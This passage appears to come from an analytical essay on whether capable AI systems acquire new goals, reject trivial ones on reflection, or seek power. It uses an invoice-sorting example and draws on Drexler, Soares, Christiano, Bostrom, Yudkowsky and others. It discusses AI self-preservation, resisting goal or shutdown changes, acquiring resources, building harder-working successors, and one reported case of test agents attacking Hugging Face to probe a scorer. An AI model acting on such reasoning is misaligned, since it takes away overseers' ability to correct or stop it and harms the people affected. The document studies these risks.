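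One bill comes from Lisbon and is in Portuguese. Another is for work on a roof, and to choose the right folder the system has to work out whether accounting rules treat the work as a repair or an improvement. A third charges for goods that the firm sent back, so the system has to read the contract and apply some law. A fourth, from a vet, looks like a mistake until the system finds out that the warehouse has a guard dog. By the end of the month the system has learned something about languages, accounting, law and dogs, but it still has only one final goal.

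This doesn't show that the system could have learned all of it from invoices, and four thousand of them would be a poor way to learn Portuguese. But it could have learned the language from other text before anyone gave it the job, or it could study a textbook when the Lisbon invoice arrived.

Machine translation is a real example of this. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, observes that a perfect translator would need to understand sport, technical subjects, cultural references and human motives, because all of these affect what a sentence means. Google trained its translation system on tens of millions of sentence pairs. One version with 278 million parameters handled 12 language pairs nearly as well as the best models that specialised in one. Researchers found that it represented sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever language they were in. Yet its task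 was still to translate text from one language to another. Knowing more about chemistry would help it translate a chemistry textbook without making it want to do chemistry.

Drexler makes a similar point about training that looks more human. Researchers have built agents that explore out of curiosity, imagine the results of their actions and imitate people in videos. He thinks such agents can learn human skills without acquiring human life goals, even if they learn an unlimited number of separate tasks. He suggests that people assume otherwise because animals evolved in competition and each had to learn from its own experience. His argument is a good reply to the idea that skills automatically bring goals, but it is weaker for a model that learns from human writing, which contains people's complaints and ambitions as well as their skills.

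### General ability without a general agent

Drexler also questions whether general ability has to belong to a single agent. He proposes comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each use limited time and resources to perform tasks for someone. Some of these services develop new ones. He regards the collection as generally intelligent because it can produce a system for any task people want done, even though no single system does everything.

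A firm that needed its invoices sorted would go to a development service, which would ask the accounts staff what they wanted, put together components for reading and filing, and test the result. If Portuguese invoices started to arrive, the service would add a translator. No one would need to build a mind that could do everything and then persuade it to do accounts. Drexler compares this collection of components to an economy, which can find new resources and technologies without having a will of its own.

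In Drexler's 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, an audience member asked when a service with increasingly general goals becomes an agent. He replied that many useful services are already agents, if an agent is something that plans and acts towards goals. A self-driving car has to do both, but its goal is limited to a journey, and he expected more powerful agents to have limited goals too. For example, a superintelligent military planner would offer commanders several strategies with different costs and let them choose, because commanders don't want to give up their power.

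Another questioner suggested that a system with both general learning and universal competence would be more useful than one with only one of them. Drexler doubted that "learning everything" was a coherent task. He asked what reward function could teach a system organic chemistry, ancient Greek and how to control a tennis-playing robot, and why anyone would think of these as one task.

Language models partly undercut Drexler's argument, because a single network has more of the general ability than his examples suggest. By training on one task, predicting text, single networks have learned a good deal of both chemistry and Greek, although not tennis. Drexler also expected systems to lose abilities they didn't need for their jobs, because that would be more efficient, so a good translator would never plan a vehicle's route. Developers have instead found it worthwhile to train one broad model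 and sell it for thousands of different jobs.

His point about desire doesn't depend on having separate networks, though. A firm can use a broad model as a service by giving it one invoice, taking the answer and ending the session. A broad model that brought its own lasting goals to each job would undermine his view. He accepts that dangerous agents would still be possible alongside services, and warns that someone could give a reinforcement learner open access to the internet and tell it to make as much money as it could.

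### Whether long tasks require wanting

Nate Soares argued in 2023 that a system can't be good at jobs that last for months and in which things keep going wrong without also behaving as if it wants something. He uses "want" in a behavioural sense. A system wants an outcome if it keeps steering towards it from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside the system. Nobody thinks an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to say so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself back in.

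Soares's reason is that the world is too complicated for anyone to write a full plan in advance. Suppose a research project needs ten experiments in a row and each has five possible results. A plan that covered every sequence would need nearly ten million branches. Instead, the system has to interpret each result as it arrives and adjust its approach to keep working towards the same target. If every setback made it switch to a different target, it would rarely reach the first one. Soares thinks wanting is a matter of degree and increases with the ability to handle long and difficult tasks.

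Even if Soares is right, the popular prediction doesn't follow. He describes persistence, which requires only one goal. A machine that dropped the invoices whenever it found something more interesting would be bad at long tasks. His argument supports expecting a capable system to be more single-minded about its goal, but not to acquire others.

Soares also claims, with less argument, that a trained system may pursue a different target from the one its developers trained it on or the one its user asked for. This could produce the brilliant machine that does invoices for the sake of some other goal. But the mismatch would come from training, and ability would only make the system better at pursuing whatever goal training gave it.

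Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, disagreed about the link between ability and wanting. A system may be very good at identifying which action would lead to the most correctly sorted invoices. To test whether it wants them sorted, he would ask it which action would lead to the most of something else. If it answers equally well, it may simply be good at working out how to achieve a given goal. The need to replan doesn't change this, since a user can ask again after every setback.

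Christiano accepted that a language model instructed to achieve something will suggest ways around obstacles, so in Soares's sense it already wants things. But the user can change what it wants by changing the instruction. The usual arguments about AI risk concern wants that people can't control or test for, and he thought Soares had switched from one sense of the word to the other. A participant who sided with Soares replied that a want that comes from a prompt is still a want, and that whether people can control it is a separate question. This is fair as a point about words, but it also means that the ability to do long tasks can't by itself show that a system would be unhappy with its assignment, because the assignment might be what it wants.

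Another difference is that Soares was talking about a whole system that acts and deals with the consequences, while Christiano was talking about a component that answers questions, which something else could call on repeatedly. Both descriptions can be true of the same machine. For example, a guided missile keeps turning towards its target even though the calculator inside it only does arithmetic.

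Training affects how far the component can stay neutral. One participant in the discussion imagined a six-month project in which a person rates how promising each hour of the AI's work seems. The AI might learn to want a good rating for the hour and never care how the project ends. This could reduce performance, though nobody in the exchange knew by how much, because the rater will sometimes misjudge what helps in the long run. Christiano expected that a system trained to earn high reward in many different settings might come to want reward, or something that usually went along with it. He didn't think long tasks had much to do with this.

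Developers now build long-running agents much as Christiano described. A program stores the user's goal and the agent's notes as text. It passes them to a language model, carries out the action the model proposes, adds the result to the notes and calls the model again. If the notes get too long, the program can shorten them or start a fresh copy of the model. The user can replace the whole goal by editing a few lines. An agent like this can return to a task after many setbacks even if the model's weights contain no lasting desire to complete it. The strongest version of Soares's claim therefore looks wrong about the model, though it may still describe the agent as a whole.

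But developers also use reinforcement learning on whole multi-step tasks, rewarding the model for finishing despite errors. This training could make the model itself more persistent, as Soares would expect. It might learn to pursue whatever goal is currently in the text, or it might become reluctant to drop a job it has started. Researchers could tell these apart by changing the goal halfway through. If the accounts manager deletes "sort the invoices" on Wednesday and writes "book the train tickets", an agent that follows the current text will start looking up trains, while one that is reluctant to drop a job might finish the invoices first or put the old instruction back.

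## Whether reflection would lead an AI to reject a trivial goal

An AI system can recognize that people would call its goal silly and still have no reason to change it. Some people expect instead that a very intelligent system would examine a goal such as sorting invoices, see that it was silly, and drop it. Tegmark feared something like this in a machine that understood where its goal came from, and Goertzel expected it of a machine that calculated pi.

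### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom also describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph. If intelligence runs along the bottom and final goals run up the side, each point represents a combination of the two, and the thesis is that an agent could in principle have nearly any combination.

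The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions, none of which covers sorting invoices. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A goal may also have to be connected to the agent's decision-making to count as the agent's own, and this takes processing power. An intelligent system that urgently wanted to become unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom adds that a possible combination of goal and intelligence may still be hard to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for moving from the claim that such combinations are possible to the much bolder claim that intelligence and motivation will have almost no relationship in practice. How likely each goal is depends on how people build AI systems, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't cover.

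Bostrom connects the thesis with Hume's view that a belief, even a belief about what is good, can't make anyone act without a desire. If Hume was right, the invoice system could learn that its work was worthless and carry on, because it had no desire to do worthwhile things. But Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves. The system might have a standing desire to sort invoices that was strong enough to outweigh such beliefs, or it might be very intelligent without ever forming them. Its design might even be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

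Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that such a man could still be excellent at prediction and planning. For example, he might find the best surgeon in the country and negotiate a good price for an unnecessarily painful operation on a Tuesday. Similarly, a system that wanted only sorted invoices might be irrational in Parfit's sense and still be very good at sorting them.

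### Making paperclips for pay

In the encyclopedia entry *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky supports the thesis with a thought experiment. Suppose aliens credibly offered people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip people made. People would have no special difficulty making a lot of paperclips. They would need to work out how many paperclips a given plan would produce and look for a plan that produced many. They would still remember to eat, and would do research if it led to better factories.

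An agent that can answer the same questions could act on the answers without being paid, because it wants paperclips for their own sake. Yudkowsky draws a weak and a strong conclusion from this. The weak one is that such an agent is possible. The strong one is that it doesn't need to be twisted, inefficient or unable to understand itself, and could make paperclips at least as well as an equally intelligent being that made them for money.

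According to Yudkowsky, the strong conclusion would be false if an agent could go on wanting paperclips only if a defect stopped it from realising how pointless they were, and this defect also limited its intelligence. A being that made paperclips for pay could admit they were pointless and still take the money. It wouldn't need the defect, so it could become more intelligent than the agent that wanted paperclips. The strong conclusion would also be false if an agent had special trouble working out how to keep wanting paperclips, or how to build a successor that wanted them, but had no such trouble with a goal such as kindness.

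The thought experiment therefore shows that planning to make paperclips isn't intellectually difficult, but it doesn't show that an agent could understand itself completely and still want them. People who expect reflection to change an AI's goal dispute that second claim. For the second point, Yudkowsky relies on researchers' mathematical descriptions of agents that reason about their own successors and keep whatever goal the researchers choose. But the most recent design, as of early 2017, needed computing time that was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements it reasoned about. If the time for a statement of size n were 2 to the power 2ⁿ, a statement of size 3 would take 256 steps and one of size 6 would take about 18 billion billion. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who rejects the thesis must believe that researchers could make these designs practical for kind agents but not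 for paperclip makers. He knows of no reason to expect that difference, though nobody had made the designs practical for either.

*Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses a similar example. A man who has to sell titanium cubes to feed his family won't stop just because he notices that cubes are boring, unless he has another way to feed his family. An AI that always takes the action that leads to the most cubes won't stop either. It might get full marks in an ethics exam and know exactly which jokes people will laugh at, but it doesn't choose actions because they are ethical or funny. On this account, the AI makes cubes even though it knows that people consider them pointless, so no defect has to be hiding anything from it.

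### What someone who denies the thesis must accept

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complex to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He then asks what would have to be true if some goal were an exception. If the exception were sorting invoices, his list would include these claims:

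- A being with unlimited intelligence and time that wanted invoices sorted could not design an efficient real-world machine with the same goal.
- A human society with huge resources, a strong motive and a million years to work on the problem could not design one either.
- No reinforcement learning and no evolutionary pressure could ever produce such a machine.
- A rich society that was determined to get its invoices sorted could not do it.

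Armstrong finds all of these claims extraordinary, and the last one contrary to everything we know about people. But a society can be determined to sort invoices because someone has threatened it, and then sorting is only an instrumental goal. Armstrong tries to answer this objection by putting the threat inside the machine. One simple component checks whether the invoices are sorted and, if they aren't, punishes the rest of the system, which is highly intelligent and wants only to avoid punishment. The machine as a whole pursues sorted invoices, but its intelligent part may still think them trivial. The design therefore shows that a brilliant system could reliably serve a trivial goal, but not that a brilliant mind would be content with one. Armstrong expects that a human-like mind in this position would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as some hostages come to sympathise with their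 captors.

He then considers the claim that every superintelligence people build would end up with one of a few goals. Designers with different goals would have a reason to prevent this, and so would a self-improving AI with different goals. The claim requires all of them to fail, even if they know about the danger and try to avoid it. Armstrong also asks why design mistakes would lead to fewer possible goals and not more. He quotes someone online who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

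Armstrong admits that his reasoning is weaker against the more modest claim that people could not build superintelligences with certain large categories of goals. He claims only to have made the thesis more likely for systems people could build, not to have proved it. Trivial goals could therefore be one of the excluded categories. His best argument against this uses an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. A much simpler agent with the goal of sorting invoices could ask the oracle which action would sort the most, then take that action. Together they would be a superintelligence with a trivial goal. The component Christiano described, which is equally good at working out how to achieve any goal, could serve as the oracle.

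### The moral realist objection

Neither Armstrong nor Yudkowsky tries to settle whether some goals really are better than others. Someone who thinks they are can argue like this:

1. Some goals are objectively worth pursuing and others are not.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would discover which are which.
3. This discovery would move the mind to act on it.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent mind with a worthless goal would give it up.

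The first premise is a form of moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. The second is a claim about moral knowledge, and moral sceptics deny it. The third is motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging that one ought to do something brings some motivation to do it. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that all three premises are true. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he accepts that the combination, if true, would defeat most of his case for expecting a paperclip maximiser to keep its goal.

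The argument needs every premise. Without the first, "sorting invoices is worthless" isn't an objective truth that a mind could discover. An intelligent mind is good at avoiding false beliefs, so more intelligence won't lead it to believe that it is.

Without the second, moral truth exists but the mind may never find it. A defender can reply that a superintelligence would master mathematics, which is also abstract, and that morality should be no harder. But a mathematician who makes a mistake can run into a contradiction. A mind that cares only about invoices doesn't obviously contradict itself, so checking its views for consistency may never lead it to a better goal.

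Without the third premise, the mind could write an excellent essay on the worthlessness of sorting invoices and then go back to sorting them.

The first premise is fairly popular among specialists. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of metaethicists (philosophers who study the nature of morality) accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% towards its opposite. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

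Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the argument requires. They say that a moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can override this motivation. An AI might not be normal or rational in the relevant sense, or its desire to sort invoices might be stronger than its moral motivation.

Dung argues that even strong internalism doesn't help. His example is the amoralist, a person who understands moral theory very well but feels no pull to act on it. A strong internalist can accept that such people exist and write good ethics papers, but would say they aren't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because they use words such as "ought" without fully meaning them. The same would be true of a superintelligence that said killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, which Dung calls "not comforting".

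If Dung is right, strong internalism makes the third premise easier to defend but the second harder. If being motivated by a moral truth is part of what it means to "discover" it, there is less reason to think that intelligence alone leads to the discovery. Someone could answer that a mind without genuine moral judgement shouldn't be called intelligent. Yudkowsky replies that a system that can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture the energy of a star, is just as powerful whatever we call it.

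Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion about invoices depends on what the moral truths are. Häggström compares a morality that consists of the Ten Commandments with one that aims for as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. Under the first, the system could keep sorting invoices every day except the Sabbath. Under the second, it would probably have to stop, because it could almost always do more good elsewhere. So the prediction that an AI would reject harmless but trivial work requires a very demanding morality, not just one that forbids turning people into paperclips.

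### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Their argument does not start from moral realism.

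Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" in the first premise means general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities taken much further, including the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. In the second premise, they take it to mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one has been given. If the word means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. If it means general intelligence in both, they doubt the second premise, because people with general intelligence do reflect on their goals and change them.

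Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a greatly improved version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. People who worry about AI expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or to plan a bank robbery to pay for a bribe, but not to think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon consider this distinction arbitrary. To plan the robbery, the program has to consider its situation beyond the game. They see no reason why a program that could do this could not also ask whether winning matters.

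Häggström agrees that the program could ask whether anything is more important than winning at Go. But if "important" means important for winning at Go, nothing is more important than winning, and a very intelligent program would know it. If it means important by some standard that doesn't depend on the program's goal, the program might well agree that other things were more important, but it would still need a reason to care about that standard. Häggström therefore thinks that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

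Dung replies that Müller and Cannon have shown only that a superintelligence would be able to reconsider its goal. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which implies that the system need not have a motive to change its goal. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online discussion that one of the two authors started, a commenter who believes in moral realism similarly argued that an AI might work out that making paperclips was morally wrong and still behave exactly as before.

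Another commenter offered AIXI-tl as a counterexample to the paper. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that earns as much reward as possible in any environment, and AIXI-tl is a version that a computer could in theory run, given an impractical amount of computing power. AIXI-tl would be superintelligent and would never change its goal. But someone replied that it can't reason about its goals at all, a point Müller and Cannon had already made in their paper. The reply is right, and it also weakens Armstrong's case, which uses AIXI to show that the thesis holds in theory, because an agent that can't question its goal is poor evidence about more reflective agents.

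The two-senses charge doesn't show that reflection would change a fixed goal, because the replies about motive answer it. But it does draw attention to the standard picture's assumption that a system's reasoning serves a goal that is stored elsewhere and that reasoning never changes. It isn't obvious that people work this way. Dung suggests that human final goals might be basic drives, such as the need to breathe and eat, which nobody reasons away. He also argues that in current AI systems the reward function determines the final goal independently of the system's reasoning ability. But as the invoice checker example showed, a trained system may want something other than its reward. It could also have picked up the human habit of changing its mind about what it wants.

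### How an agent judges a change to its own goal

Suppose the invoice system has a clear final goal, sorting invoices, and can rewrite it. It considers switching to the goal of proving theorems. It first predicts that it will sort about 48,000 invoices over the next year if it keeps its current goal, or prove 300 excellent theorems and sort no invoices if it switches.

Then it has to decide which future is better. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it counts invoices. By that measure the comparison is 48,000 to 0, and it keeps the goal it has. If U is the system's present goal and V is the proposed one, the system will make the change only if

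expected U after switching to V > expected U after keeping U

The system gives the theorems no weight in this comparison. It would be delighted with its 300 theorems after the change, but it doesn't value that future delight now. Yudkowsky gives the example of a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and knows he would kill people after taking it.

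The rule allows some changes. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of a Swedish mountain. The maximiser obeys, because this leads to more paperclips. An agent whose decision theory is designed to resist blackmail might refuse.

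Bostrom lists less violent cases. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises and let others verify this so that they would trade with it. It might also delete part of a goal if storing that part used more resources than it was likely to justify. For example, the invoice system could drop a rule about bills that arrive by telegram. Some agents also have final goals about their own goals, such as a wish to become more compassionate.

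A system whose final goal is to do what the accounts manager asks might accept a much larger change. If the manager asked it to start caring about theorems for their own sake, refusing would go against its present goal. This system could give up its goal by following the same rule that makes the invoice system keep its own.

Some limits on an AI's behaviour may be harder to preserve than a trivial goal. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) calls a property reflectively stable if an AI that can modify itself chooses to keep it. The paper reports that early research failed to find a stable goal that combined an outside task with indifference to being shut down. An AI that processes invoices and doesn't mind being switched off might have no reason to preserve that indifference when it rewrites itself. If it lost the indifference, it would still have the trivial task but would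 no longer be as easy to control.

All of this assumes that the system has an explicit goal, knows what the goal is and judges everything by it. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't broaden its view and see that preserving ecosystems was better. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some deeper standard. He later conceded that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable goal such as maximising paperclips.

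Many people imagine something like Lindenfors's machine when they predict that an AI would come to reject its assigned goal. Such a machine could exist, and it might stop making paperclips as soon as it learned about ecosystems, but only because it already had the deeper standard. An equally intelligent machine without that standard could learn the same facts and go on making paperclips.

Yudkowsky reports another doubt, from Christiano, who saw a significant chance, though less than even, that only some goals can survive reflection in a powerful AI with limited computing power. For example, a system might be able to check that a new version of itself responded correctly to its sensors, but not that it cared about anything beyond them. The invoice system might then end up caring about the on-screen count of invoices it has sorted. Reflection would have changed its goal, but the new goal would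 be no nobler than the old one.

### Conflicting and vague goals

A trained system may have no single goal to consult. Suppose that it has three separate tendencies: it likes accuracy, speed and the manager's approval. When it finds a smudged invoice, it can recheck it, file it at once or ask the manager. The tendencies rank these options differently:

| Tendency | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
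|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Recheck | Ask | File at once |
| Speed | File at once | Recheck | Ask |
| Approval | Ask | File at once | Recheck |

Suppose any two tendencies can outvote the third. Rechecking beats asking, asking beats filing at once, and filing at once beats rechecking. If the system first compares rechecking with asking, and then compares the winner with filing at once, it will decide to file at once. If it starts by comparing asking with filing at once, it will decide to recheck. A system that reflected on this conflict and made the winner a permanent rule could become careful or careless depending on which comparison it happened to make first. It would keep sorting invoices either way, because none of its tendencies concerns whether the work is important.

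In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that human goals change in a similarly messy way. They know several people who trace their outlook on life to a single thought they had one day when they were about five, six or seven. Someone who drives to the same shop a hundred times may become fond of the route and miss it after moving house. People have also come to care about the victims of slavery after years of indifference, which looks like a change in final values and not just in strategy.

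Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AIs to change in messy ways, but not to become more like people. They think an AI's preferences would be strange from the start, and that it would use its present preferences to decide which other preferences to keep. An AI that wanted to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall would approve of that desire because it led to more giant cheesecakes.

They also think that reflection could make an AI less restless. A curious AI might decide that it could replace its curiosity with a direct calculation of what new information was worth. People tend to be fond of their curiosity and would hesitate to give it up, but an AI without that fondness would have no reason to. An invoice-sorting system that kept returning to neglected text-recognition programs might, after reflecting, remove the habit and continue sorting.

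This part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends heavily on where the AI's preferences come from. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AIs by default lack all of the human motivational machinery. That is reasonable for a machine designed from scratch to make cubes, but less obvious for a language model, which has learned from human writing. If the model picked up the human preference for meaningful work, it could reject a trivial assignment by its own present standards. Their argument about self-editing would then predict the discontent they consider unlikely.

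In the summer of 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares asked the free version of ChatGPT how it would like to be different. It replied that it would like to remember conversations across sessions and better grasp ambiguity and emotion, so that it could be more helpful. It didn't ask for more interesting work. Yudkowsky and Soares give the reply little weight, because language models will also say they are hungry. The reply may show only what a helpful assistant is expected to say.

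In the online discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, one participant imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become much more intelligent. Neither has to change sides, because each prefers their country for historical reasons, not logical ones. But a person who believes in equal concern for all beings and also eats meat may find that the two conflict and may have to give one up. On this view, reflection removes conflicting combinations of values and leaves many different stable ones. Another participant pointed out that people also stop changing because they get set in their ways, so a system may settle on a goal that it would have rejected after more thought.

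Häggström says it is unclear how often, if at all, a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals, and that this may depend on its design. A commenter in the same discussion, who didn't expect reflection to change an AI's goal, described what might happen if it did. An AI devoted to Go could destroy all life, fill the galaxies with computers and prove every possible theorem about the game, and then realise 30 million years later that Go didn't matter.

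Today's language models can question their goals in text, but they can't yet freely rewrite their own weights. An agent that wrote in its notes that sorting invoices was meaningless might start to neglect the work. But the accounts manager could delete the notes and start a new session, and the agent would then have to reach that conclusion again.

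## Whether a limited goal keeps behaviour limited

A system that never gives up its goal of sorting invoices may still do much more than sort them. It might try to get more computers or stop people from switching it off, because either would help it sort. How far it goes depends on how much such steps would help the sorting and how much they would hinder it.

### Why different goals call for the same means

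According to Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the most prominent advocates of instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals call for the same means, are the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who wrote about it in 2008, and Bostrom, who followed in 2012. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists five kinds of means that Bostrom identified, and the invoice system has a use for each of them:

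- Self-preservation: the system can't sort invoices if someone has deleted it.
- Goal-content integrity, or keeping its present final goal: if it came to prefer theorems, it would stop sorting.
- Cognitive enhancement: a more intelligent system makes fewer mistakes with difficult invoices.
- Technological perfection: better scanners and software can read more of them.
- Resource acquisition: money and computers pay for all of this.

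A system whose goal was to prove theorems or protect whales would have the same five reasons, even if it didn't fear death or enjoy being rich.

Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things that are useful for a wide range of goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He adds that wanting some money or influence is much less extreme than wanting total and permanent control over humanity. The usual argument that power-seeking AI will cause a catastrophe requires agents that would seek such control.

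The invoice system has only one final goal, so it has no such scruples. But if that goal is limited in amount, gaining more means may do very little to help the system achieve it.

### Making 100 paperclips

Imagine a maximiser that assigns a value of 1 to any future in which at least 100 paperclips exist and 0 to any other. The 101st clip adds nothing. The agent makes 100 clips and is 99.9% sure that it has enough, but it may have miscounted. If it recounts and makes up any shortfall, the probability rises to 99.99%. The gain in expected value is

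0.9999 − 0.9990 = 0.0009

If effort carries no penalty, the agent recounts, because a gain of 0.0009 is more than 0. If each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the next two add 0.00009 and 0.000009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the agent always has a reason to check again, like Bostrom's maximiser with its 32 clips. The 100-clip agent also has a reason to make spare clips, install cameras and build a second warehouse in case the first one burns down.

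The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, imagines an AI that uses a large share of the world's resources to recheck that it has cleaned the dust from exactly one room. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that only wants one particular car to be red. It could still spend energy making extra sure of the colour and defending the car against anyone with blue paint. These defences make sense only if the car has to stay red. An AI that wanted the car to be red at noon on Friday would have no reason to guard it on Saturday.

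A penalty for effort can make the 100-clip agent stop. If the penalty for each recount is 0.001 on the same scale, recounting gives the agent 0.9999 − 0.001 = 0.9989, which is less than the 0.9990 it already has. If the penalty is only 0.00001, the agent recounts twice and then stops, because a third recount would add just 0.000009.

Using up a resource deters an agent only if the agent itself cares about that resource. The electricity for a recount may cost the factory money, but this makes no difference to an agent that values only clips. Even an agent that cares about saving effort could choose a step that takes almost no effort and does a great deal of damage to others.

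Risk can limit what this agent does even if its goal includes no penalty for effort. Once it is 99.9% sure that it has at least 100 clips, nothing it does can raise that probability by more than 0.1 percentage points. It will therefore reject any plan with more than a 0.1% chance of leaving it with fewer than 100 clips. Seizing the factory would probably fail this test if the owners might respond by melting everything down. But a system far more capable than anyone who could stop it might judge the risk to be lower.

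An agent with little chance of reaching its goal by legitimate means would take bigger risks. If it had only a 30% chance of buying enough wire to make the clips, it would prefer to steal the wire if the theft was more than 30% likely to succeed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a bounded cybersecurity test, which many of them had no legitimate way to pass, attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the research nonprofit METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

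### Accepting a plan that is good enough

Suppose a satisficer has the goal of making at least 100 paperclips and accepts any plan with a 95% chance of success. It can make the clips, calculate that its chance of success is already well above 95%, and stop without pursuing the last 0.0009 of probability.

But the threshold is only a minimum. The satisficer might also consider taking over a steelworks, making a billion clips and posting guards around them, which could have a 99.999% chance of success. Both plans meet the threshold, and the satisficer's goal doesn't favour the modest one. Its choice depends on something else, such as which plan it thinks of first. If it picks at random from the plans that meet the threshold, and one in 1,000 of them is extreme, it has about a 39% chance of picking at least one extreme plan over 500 jobs.

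A high threshold makes extreme plans more likely. If the satisficer's threshold were 99.995%, making 100 clips and recounting them once would not be enough. It would have to do more and would begin to behave like a maximiser.

Yudkowsky and Soares raise another objection in *Can we just make it lazy?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*. They imagine a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a much harder-working mind and give it all the work. A lazy AI might do the same, or might "cure" its own laziness if that took little effort. They conclude that satisficing AIs "aren't a stable equilibrium".

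An ordinary invoice system that avoided effort wouldn't build a new mind, because that would be far more work than sorting the invoices. The objection is stronger for a system so capable that both are easy. Even then, the satisficer would only have no reason not to build a maximiser, which doesn't mean that it would choose to. But choosing to do so once would be enough, because the maximiser would have no reason to hand the work back.

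In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether developers could train an AI to limit its effort by penalising it for doing more than a problem required or for persisting when the effort wasn't worthwhile. They doubt that companies would do this, because hard-working agents are more profitable. If a large international project tried it, they would expect a superficial fix that failed as the AI became more capable and modified itself. In their view, a plan to push the world in some direction has a simpler structure than a plan to push it only a little and without building anything that pushes harder.

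This is a prediction about systems that nobody has built, though they call it a recurring lesson of past research. The 100-clip agent shows why the prediction might be right. A penalty of 0.001 for each of the agent's own recounts is easy to write down. But the agent could avoid the penalty by building a helper to do the recounting, and a rule covering everything a helper might do would be much harder to write.

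### One insatiable preference among many

Laziness is also different from being easily satisfied, since someone who would never spend a weekend working on malaria might still want it gone. Yudkowsky and Soares ask people who say they have no great ambitions whether they might consider wiping out malaria if they had a reliable genie that warned them about every side effect of a wish.

They use the same idea to argue that an AI with many preferences probably couldn't be satisfied. A person who needs only so much oxygen may still want to improve the world without limit, and would then always have a use for more resources. An AI might satisfy nearly all of its preferences with one nuclear power station, but a single insatiable preference would give it a use for all other resources. A preference for something it was never certain it had achieved, or for something it wanted to protect until the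 end of time, could have the same effect.

If an AI has 20 preferences, and each has a 5% chance of being insatiable independently of the others, the chance that at least one is insatiable is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The 5% is made up, and the result depends heavily on it. With 1%, the result would be about 18%. The calculation also assumes that the preferences are independent. If they all came from the same feature of training, they might all be insatiable or all be satiable, and the chance of at least one insatiable preference would then be only 5%.

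An insatiable preference affects what an AI does only if it carries enough weight against the AI's other preferences. Suppose each doubling of the AI's resources is worth 0.01 to it, without limit, and leaving people unharmed is worth 1. The AI would have to double its resources 100 times, multiplying them by about 10³⁰, to make up for harming people. It would always want more resources, but it wouldn't harm people for a smaller gain. If people's safety were worth nothing to it, even a gain of 0.01 would be enough reason to harm them.

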